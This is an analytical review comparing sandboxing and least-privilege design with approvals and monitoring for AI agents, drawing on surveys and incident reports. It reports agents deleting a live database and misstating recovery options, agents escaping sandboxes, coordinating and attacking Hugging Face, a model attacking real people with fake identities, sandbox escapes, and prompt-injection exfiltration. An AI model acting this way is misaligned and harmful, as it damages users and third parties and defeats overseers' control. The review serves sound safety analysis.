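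He also had full authority over the project. Davis and colleagues warn that in a larger organisation, where several teams and review boards divide this authority, the same failure may lead only to a local patch. An employee who notices that an invoice agent keeps choosing the wrong account may be able to add an instruction but not change the accounting system. A firm that wants to learn from failures therefore has to decide who may change the design.

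The case involved one expert and one set of tools, and the researchers did not measure governance itself. The professor led the classification of his own notes. A second author independently classified a sample of 10 and largely agreed with him, but this agreement supports the labels more than the theory. Davis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and leave their predictions for others to test. They predict, for example, that teams will sustain their speed if they turn failures into fixed controls, but not if they rely on inspection.

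There was also no parallel project that kept the audit agents, so it is hard to tell how much the catalogue helped and how much the professor's growing experience did. A stronger model might have audited the code more reliably. The case does not show that this way of working is sustainable for the engineer. Davis and colleagues report that the professor used the tools obsessively, paid less attention to personal relationships and suffered physical strain from long sessions.

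### From permission prompts to a sandbox

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, deals with agents that act for millions of users instead of one expert. According to Anthropic, safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. The company therefore looks for ways to cap that damage.

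When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users developed approval fatigue within weeks, so Anthropic added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can read files but can write only within the project folder, and the network is off by default. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

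Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent's sandbox needs to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send private files to an outsider. An agent that could change any file might be able to disable the network limit.

The 84 per cent figure measures interruptions. Anthropic does not say whether harmful actions also fell, and gives no evidence on whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. The result does show that a design measure can replace most of the checks that a control requires. If the agent cannot write outside the project folder, the user no longer has to check each command for writes outside it. The agent can still damage files inside the folder, so the user needs backups or a way to undo changes.

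An internal exercise shows why Anthropic does not rely on the model to refuse harmful work. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that would leak credentials, and the agent completed the task in 24 of 25 runs. Defences in the model compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, so they are likely to miss a harmful request that comes from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's files and network access would have worked. All the runs used the same task, so they do not measure how often such deceptions succeed in general.

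Anthropic still uses controls alongside containment. It describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. It also reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, so a firm cannot assume a boundary will hold just because the design includes it.

In its account of auto mode, Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because engineers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Willison (2025), in *Claude Code for web*, regards sandboxing as the only credible approach to agent safety, but he worries that one of Anthropic's default allowlists, which covers dozens of websites, could include an unintended route for data to leave.

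### Limits that suit the user

Anthropic isolated agents in different ways, depending on what users needed and how well they could supervise the agents. The table shows the arrangements Anthropic described in May 2026.

| Product | Form of isolation | What the agent could damage | What the user had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when running code | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of the container | No technical commands |
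| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | Commands that need extra access |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user shares | No technical commands |

Most Claude Code users are programmers, who can often tell what a command will do. Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to expect Cowork's users to judge commands. The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could see only the folders shared with it, and the user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. This version also had no equivalent of the Claude Code program that runs outside the sandbox and can grant exceptions. That program might grant one because a user is tired or an instruction is misleading.

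The choice between design and governance can obscure the useful question of how well the user can supervise the agent. An accountant may be good at judging whether an agent used the right expense category but bad at judging whether a script is safe to run. A firm could let the accountant approve the category and run the script in an isolated environment.

### When the virtual machine fails

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during start-up made the product unusable and the agent could not help the user find the fault. A design measure caused this stoppage, although critics associate stoppages of this kind with brittle controls.

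Anthropic moved the agent loop, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, out of the virtual machine. The agent's code still ran inside, and Anthropic says the effect on security was minimal. However, the *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the agent then read and changed files and fetched web pages directly on the user's computer. For these actions, the application checked permissions on each request instead of confining the agent to the virtual machine. File and web tools therefore kept working when the virtual machine was down, although commands did not.

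Anthropic also moved the local programs that give the agent extra tools out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the machine could break them. Some could not run inside it because they had to communicate with databases on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats these programs like other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This adds a governance task that the original design had partly avoided.

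Anthropic has since changed Cowork's design again. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork now runs by default in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers, though existing desktop installations can still run it locally. The cloud version doesn't need a virtual machine on the user's computer, but it sends any local file the agent opens to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some firms may not accept. Because each version has different drawbacks, a customer that approved the first would need to review the later ones.

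### Isolation and monitoring

Isolation can also interfere with an organisation's monitoring. Many firms install endpoint security software, which checks employees' computers for suspicious activity. Business customers asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork. The virtual machine that isolated the agent from the rest of the computer also kept the security software out, so the software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what the agent was doing in it.

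Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but acknowledged that this is "not the same as live monitoring". At one stage, the company's standard audit logs also omitted Cowork's activity, as did its Compliance API, which customers use to retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a trial service that gives enterprise customers transcripts of prompts, responses and tool activity.

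Endpoint security software still cannot monitor the virtual machine or the cloud sessions. Customers have a fuller record than before, but it comes from the company that supplies the agent. A firm whose compliance rules require its own live view of every computer may have to either relax that requirement or not use Cowork.

Logs can also fail to show a problem. Anthropic notes that if planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The six cyber agencies' procurement example involves the same difficulty. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool output before the agent reads it, although this adds delay and does not catch everything.

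It advises other builders to discuss visibility with customers early. For a firm designing its own agent, this means asking the security team what they need to see before choosing how to isolate the agent. The firm can add a monitoring channel later, as Anthropic's transcripts show, but until then it may be running an agent that its staff cannot observe.

### Home-made components

Across Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, but a proxy the company had written itself failed. The proxy controls where an agent can send data, and an outside researcher reported that data could leave through it. Anthropic then changed the design. The company explains that widely used isolation software, unlike new components, has survived years of attacks.

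Anthropic also began treating each entry on an agent's list of permitted destinations as permission to use everything the agent can reach there. For example, a firm might let an invoice agent visit its bank's website to download statements. Unless the agent's login is restricted, the same permission could let it change the firm's contact details or make a payment.

Anthropic has little to gain from exaggerating faults in its own software, so its admission is fairly credible. The comparison between components is less certain, because Anthropic focused its security review of at least one product on the newer parts, which made it more likely to find faults there. Even so, a firm planning to write its own sandbox or filter has good reason to use established software where it can and to have outsiders test whatever it must build.

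## Surveys of organisations that use agents

Surveys suggest that most teams both limit what an agent can do and have people check its work. Because teams usually do both, it is hard to tell from a survey whether one could replace the other.

### What teams with working agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or a pilot. About 68 per cent of these agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five.

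In the interviews, teams explained how they set such limits. In 16 of the 20 cases, engineers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent used in insurance, for example, always looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides only how to complete each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent worked inside a sandbox, and the team ran strict tests before any of its code went live.

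Teams also used design to manage security. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting ones.

Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners achieve reliability more through "system-level design" than through better models or algorithms. They use the term broadly, to include read-only access and fixed workflows but also human approval at critical steps, which is a control. The study therefore supports using design and controls together, and gives no reason to think that the teams could have dropped the human checks.

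These limits made agents less capable, and Pan and colleagues write that organisations deliberately accepted this to keep control. At one company, an agent can diagnose system faults, write a bug report and propose a plan, but an engineer has to make the repair. Older software with its own security and compliance requirements also limited what some agents could do. The researchers did not measure how much useful work the teams lost. Most teams could wait for a check, since 66 per cent of respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer.

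### The numbers behind the percentages

Respondents could skip any question, so some of the best-known results rest on few answers.

| Result for deployed agents | Share | People who answered | Approximate number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | 41 |
| Uses human checks to evaluate the agent | 74% | 31 | 23 |
| Ranks core technical performance as the top challenge | 38% | 29 | 11 |
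| Ranks transparency and governance as the top challenge | 3% | 29 | 1 |

The last row represents one person, so it does not show that governance hardly matters to practitioners. The category also covered explainability, fairness and accountability, while security was classified separately.

The 74 per cent figure is the share of agents for which any human evaluation was used. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share that depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52 per cent chose automated judging by a model. The figure also includes checks made during development, so it does not mean that people approve the actions of three-quarters of agents.

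The researchers recruited respondents through a Berkeley conference on agents, a practitioners' meetup, an online course and professional networks. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Only 111 of the 306 respondents stated what stage their system had reached.

Pan and colleagues also compared the deployed agents with their full sample, which included prototypes and research systems. Agents in the full sample tended to run for more steps. The researchers believe that teams tighten an agent's limits before releasing it. They may be right, but they did not follow the same agents over time, and the difference may instead arise because prototypes attempt different work.

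### Signs of change in 2026

Models have improved greatly since those interviews. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would show what agents can do rather than what their builders report. For now, the newer evidence comes mainly from companies that sell AI products or services.

Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research surveyed 500 large organisations. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that almost 60 per cent said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* reports more ambitious use, with 57 per cent of organisations using agents for multi-stage workflows. Both results can be true, because an agent can follow a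 simple script through several stages. Neither shows whether the ten-step limit has loosened.

A review of products shows more about how measures combine. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 production systems and found that 16 let users configure the agent's scope and 15 asked for approval at runtime, so at least 10 did both. The paper treats the popularity of human approval as an "unambiguous" signal that it is more reliable than current automated alternatives, but popularity is weak evidence of that. Developers may choose approval prompts because they are easy to build, and people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

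### How organisations rate their own governance

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its report *State of AI in the Enterprise*. About 21 per cent said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The common claim that roughly 80 per cent of companies lack mature governance for agents comes from this survey.

That claim is less alarming given that only 23 per cent of the companies in the same survey used agents even moderately. Many of those without mature governance may therefore have had few agents to govern. The future is more worrying, since 74 per cent expected at least moderate use within two years.

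The question also mixes design with control. In a shorter article, Deloitte says immature companies lack real-time monitoring, audit trails, and clear boundaries on which decisions an agent can make alone. Setting those boundaries is much of what Whatcott wants firms to do before deployment. A company could therefore rate itself immature either because it never defined the agent's job or because it defined the job well but has no monitoring.

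Leaders may also be wrong about their own companies. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94 per cent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent had enforced that limit. SecurityBrief UK reports that 65 per cent of organisations in the same survey had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.

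Employees also do not always follow a strict policy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which applied reviews meant for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. Markovic (2026) recounts in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. An executive at such a company might sincerely describe its governance as mature, even though its approval process is brittle because staff bypass it.

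### What developers disclose

Self-ratings can be checked against public documents, but these often lack safety information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 prominent agents, including guardrails, sandboxing and outside testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56 per cent. For agents that automate business workflows, the share was 66 per cent.

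Only four agents had their own system card, a developer's account of a system's risks and test results. Developers more often publish this information for the underlying model, which leaves out the tools and permissions that determine what an agent can do. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or virtual machines. For seven of the 13 business platforms, the documentation described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing or other containment. A firm that buys one of these platforms may have to do much of the design work itself.

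Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an agent may have a safeguard even if they found no document describing it. They asked the developers for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Even complete documents would not be enough to determine how a customer's agent behaves. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically when data changes and run without approval. Two firms with the same product may therefore have quite different designs, and a survey that recorded only which product they use would treat them as the same.

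### The Gartner forecast

Gartner (2026) forecast in a May press release that 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027. It published no survey, sample or method with the forecast, so readers cannot judge how likely it is to be right.

Gartner attributes the expected failures to governance gaps that firms discover only after something goes wrong in production. In particular, it blames firms for governing all agents the same way, either locking them down or trusting them fully. More autonomous agents then face too few restrictions, and simple agents face too many, which slows work and leads employees to build agents outside official channels. Gartner also says firms confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access.

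TechRadar changed this argument in its headline, *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back*, although the article later mentions uniform controls. A manager who read only the headline might add the same approval process to every agent, which Gartner warns against.

Gartner's remedy depends heavily on design, because a firm must decide what an agent can do before it can choose the right controls. Gartner sorts agents into four levels, and those at the lowest two can read data but cannot change anything. It recommends light controls for an agent that only summarises documents, and continuous monitoring, rapid reversal of mistakes and automatic shutdown for one that acts alone.

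The forecast would also be hard to check. A firm with 200 agents might count towards it after reducing the authority of just one, and reducing an agent's authority after a minor error could be a sign that governance works.

### Why design and governance are hard to separate

Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) states that companies using AI governance put over 12 times more AI projects into production than those that do not. The data come from Databricks' own platform, where it sells a governance product, and the company calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale. However, companies with many projects have more need of a governance tool, so the projects may have led to the purchase. Large companies are also likely to have both more projects and more governance tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the relationship as a correlation and notes that Databricks' customers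 do not statistically represent all enterprises. The number of projects in production also does not measure their safety.

Another survey produced a similar figure supporting the design-first approach. BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Threat* (2026), an article based on a company announcement, reports security incidents at 76 per cent of organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions and 17 per cent of those that enforced least privilege. Least privilege plausibly explains part of this difference, but organisations that restrict permissions may also monitor their systems better and choose safer tasks. Others may have recognised that their permissions were excessive only because an incident led them to check.

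Confounding occurs when a third factor, such as how careful a firm is, affects both the safeguard and the outcome. Suppose that 10 per cent of firms with tightly designed agents have an incident each year, compared with 40 per cent of firms with loosely designed ones, and that governance makes no difference. Because careful firms tend to have both good design and mature governance, a survey would still find fewer incidents among firms with mature governance.

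| | Incidents with mature governance | Incidents without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tight design | 8 of 80 firms | 2 of 20 firms |
| Loose design | 8 of 20 firms | 32 of 80 firms |
| All firms | 16 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

In a survey that asked only about governance, governance would appear to more than halve the number of incidents, even though the whole reduction came from design. With the labels swapped, the same numbers would make design look effective when governance had caused the reduction. Researchers who correlate change-approval rules with software teams' performance face the same problem.

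The absence of failed projects also distorts the findings, because Pan and colleagues drew their main conclusions from agents that had reached production or a pilot. If teams abandoned many tightly limited agents because they were not useful enough, or many with short step limits because they were still unreliable, the main results would not show it. A method that successful teams used may have failed just as often elsewhere.

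Sponsors can also influence which questions a survey includes. The Cloud Security Alliance ran a survey of 418 IT and security professionals and discloses that Token Security paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. Token sells software that finds agents and restricts their access. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, which reduces the risk of biased interpretation more than the risk of biased questions. Sponsors' commercial interests do not all favour the same approach, since Databricks sells governance products and Token's products include least-privilege controls.

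### What a better survey would ask

To separate the two effects, a survey would need to ask about individual agents, since one company may have both a read-only research assistant and an agent that pays suppliers. It would also ask for records where possible.

| Subject | What the survey would ask about each agent |
|---|---|
| Design | Which tools and data can it use, according to its permission records, and which of its actions are irreversible? |
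| Controls | Which actions does a person or an automatic check examine, and how many planted harmful requests does each catch? |
| Task | What work does it do, how many actions does it take each month, and how costly could a mistake be? |
| Harm | How many harmful actions took effect, how many did a control stop, and how did the firm find out? |
| Utility | What share of legitimate tasks does it complete, and how much staff time does checking take? |
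| Timing | When did the firm change each permission or control, and was this before or after an incident? |
| Withdrawal | If the firm has withdrawn the agent, why? |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, supports asking for this much detail about design. What users could see, stop and undo depended on how the organisation had configured the agent as well as on the model. Every type of failure occurred at both autonomy levels in the study, so asking only how autonomous an agent is would not be enough.

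The question about how a firm discovered harm matters because firms with better monitoring find more incidents. A firm with no logs might honestly report none. Asking separately about harmful actions that a control stopped would also keep a firm with working controls from looking unsafe for reporting them.

The researchers would still need enough loosely designed agents under strong controls, and enough tightly designed agents under few controls, doing similar tasks. Surveys of careful and careless firms contain few of either, so the researchers would need to seek out firms that have them. The invented example has only 20 firms in each of these two groups. Although the groups' true incident rates differ fourfold, chance alone could produce a gap as large as 8 incidents to 2 about six times in a hundred.

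Even then, researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. A company with many similar agents could get a clearer answer by tightening their permissions in a random order while leaving the controls unchanged. It could then compare the agents it had already restricted with those it had not yet restricted.

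## What incident reports show

Incident reports describe details that surveys rarely collect, such as the permissions an agent held and the order in which its safeguards failed. They can show how a safeguard fails but not how often. For each of three well-documented incidents and one cancelled release, this section describes what the agent could reach, which controls were in place, what happened, which design change would have made it impossible, and which control could have stopped it.

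### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the live database. According to the news site SFist (2025), his directions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also records repeated instructions not to make changes.

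The agent was doing development work but had access to the production database, which held real data. The freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, so nothing blocked commands that violated it.

Replit had a rollback feature that included database changes, according to a description quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. But Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work in this case, and he then recovered the data manually. For a time, his use of the feature depended on what the agent told him about it. A firm can avoid this by making sure its staff know how to restore data without asking the agent.

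Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, which Masad said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. It also improved rollback and developed a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

Separating the development database from the live one removes access that development work does not need. It does not help when an agent's job includes changing the live database, for example to release a new version of the application. That agent would still need backups and a control such as an enforced approval step for deletions. An approval prompt might also have saved Lemkin's database, since he had just banned all changes and so had good reason to refuse, but the incident does not show whether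 he would have read the prompt carefully.

Several news reports quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model generated that text afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes without internet access and that OpenAI intended them to work separately. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software that could reach the internet. The agents used this service to leave each other messages. They also used it to escape the sandboxes by exploiting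 previously unknown flaws.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

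The weakness in the design was an indirect connection. Besides its own tools, an agent can potentially reach anything those tools can reach. For example, an invoice agent without a payment tool can still cause a payment if it can write to a folder from which the payment software takes its orders. A review that only listed the agent's tools would miss such a connection.

After the incident, OpenAI removed the shared service from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network limits, and bars such work from reaching the internet through another service. These changes would have closed the route the agents took, but others may exist. OpenAI had also tested and approved the original sandbox, and after it closed the known routes on 5 and 6 July, agents found a new one by 8 July. Withholding a tool avoids this kind of failure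 because it does not depend on complicated software to isolate the agent.

Some controls were working. The table shows the main signs that OpenAI's staff noticed and what they did.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the significance of the message board |
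| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took it offline, closed known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the test, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

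Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights an alert that came two weeks before the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July. Detection worked, but the decision that followed failed, much as the manufacturer's staff failed to act on an engineer's warning before Three Mile Island. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they no longer have to justify stopping. Whatcott wants firms to make this kind of decision before an agent starts.

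OpenAI also reports that it ran the test without the safeguards it gives customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It did not use its chain-of-thought monitoring either, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it used the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT.

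These findings suggest that the missing controls mattered, but OpenAI reached them after using what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this type of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check the company's claims. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which had not happened in June.

In August OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and every reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from scores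 for its attempts.

The tasks were part of the design and contributed to the incident. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training agents to stop or ask for clarification when they cannot complete a task. A firm can make the same change in its instructions, for example by telling an invoice agent that reporting an invoice with no match is an acceptable result.

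The models' own restraint offered little protection. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly joined it and a few refused. Agents joined even though their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

### Internet access left on by choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in the same month, although no agent escaped. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents attacked a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access to download tools and had the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in all against real people and organisations.

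Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Someone else suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

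The maintainer succeeded where most of Anthropic's paid testers had failed, but one success does not show how often maintainers would catch such code. In any case, AISI could not have relied on a control operated by a stranger.

The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI did not discover them until 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Monitoring designed for this test might have detected or blocked the actions sooner.

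A tighter design could have let agents download approved tools while blocking the rest of the internet. AISI already used such limits in all its other tests. It left them out here because real attackers can use the whole internet, so restricting access would have made the test less realistic. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. A firm can make the same mistake if it upgrades the model behind an agent but keeps the permissions it chose for a weaker one.

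Some task descriptions also contained errors that made the intended solution look impossible. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary, but the instruction might not have been enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulations and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A monitor that reads this reasoning might mistake an attack on a real person for part of an exercise.

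AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it could resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. In its October account, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is a design-first principle, though AISI also added monitoring.

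### A release that a test stopped

The fourth case favours governance, because a check before release caught a fault that development had not removed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

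OpenAI was in a better position to decide than the on-call staff in June, because it had a standard to compare the model with and customers did not yet depend on it. A false alarm would have delayed a product, but a missed fault would have reached every customer. A firm can create similar conditions for its own agents by setting a pass mark and then testing each new version on old cases before it goes live.

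A check before public release cannot prevent harm during development. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's later checks also covered internal work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an earlier Astra model, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The journalist Seetharaman reports that OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

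The shelved release is also weak evidence on whether governance can replace system design. The fault lay in the model's behaviour, and the test did not change any customer's tools or permissions. A customer that gave its agent access to every bank account would be exposed even with a model that passed, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have posed little risk to a customer whose agent could only read public documents. Nobody can know how much harm the model would have done.

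### Design failure and control failure

For almost any incident, someone can name a permission whose absence would have prevented it, but it is more useful to ask whether the agent could still have done its work without that permission.

| Case | Design change | Effect on legitimate work | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No access to the live database during development | Little or none | Enforced approval for deletions |
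| Hugging Face | No shared service that links agents to each other and the internet | Agents need another way to install software | Pausing the run after the June alert |
| AISI | Internet access only for approved downloads | A less realistic test | Live monitoring that blocks actions outside the task |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None that removes the fault, though narrow permissions would limit the damage | Depends on the customer's task | The pre-release test that OpenAI ran |

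The Replit case is the clearest example of a design failure. The agent had access it did not need, and removing that access would have prevented the deletion with almost no drawback. But no strong control was in place, so the case does not show that such a control would have failed.

Both design and control failed at OpenAI. The records show that the agents' isolation had broken down by late May and that staff decided on 27 June not to stop the test. Better isolation or a different decision could have prevented the attack, so calling either failure the sole cause would be misleading.

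The AISI incident does not separate the effects of design from those of governance, because the institute had chosen both wide access and weak controls for the same test. In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, a control worked, but there was no design failure to compare it with. None of the four cases involved a loosely designed agent under strong, fully active controls, so none tests whether governance can replace design.

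### The limits of learning from incidents

Hindsight makes a missing design feature look more obvious than it was. OpenAI's investigators now know that the agents got out through the package service. Before the incident, it was one of many pieces of infrastructure that somebody might have worried about, and most of the others caused no harm. Fair criticism has to rest on what people knew at the time. By that standard, the decision of 27 June is easier to fault than the failure to find the unknown software flaws, because staff had already traced the alert to agents using the service in a way nobody intended.

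Organisations also rarely publish the incidents they prevent. If a firm's reviewers stopped 990 of 1,000 harmful actions and the firm reported only the rest, outsiders would read about ten failures of human review and no successes. Design successes are even harder to see, since an agent without a payment tool may never attempt a payment that could be logged. Counting published incidents would therefore understate the value of both approaches, by unknown amounts.

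Some incidents go unnoticed even by the organisation responsible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set containing the fourth, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In all four cases, a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. A firm's design would look sound despite the same error, and the firm might discover the error only through an audit.

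Companies write many of the reports themselves, and AISI was also investigating its own mistakes. OpenAI benefits if readers believe that the safeguards in its commercial products would have prevented the attack, so that claim needs outside confirmation. Its admission that staff saw warnings and let the test continue is more credible because it is embarrassing.

Outside investigators had restricted access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier warnings. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not cover how OpenAI ran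 its investigation or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

The two incidents of July 2026 happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. An invoice agent has an easier task and normally runs with its safeguards on, so nobody can estimate its risk from these cases. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

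## What software delivery, finance and surgery show

Companies and hospitals relied on approvals and checklists long before AI agents existed, so researchers have had time to compare outcomes under more and less control. The findings are mixed. A surgical checklist was associated with far fewer deaths in one study but made no clear difference in a much larger one. Little evidence supports approval boards for software changes.

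### Approval boards in software delivery

Many companies require a significant software change to be approved by people outside the team that wrote it, often a change advisory board, before it goes live. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google, surveys software professionals about such practices. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required approval from an outside body or a senior manager. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

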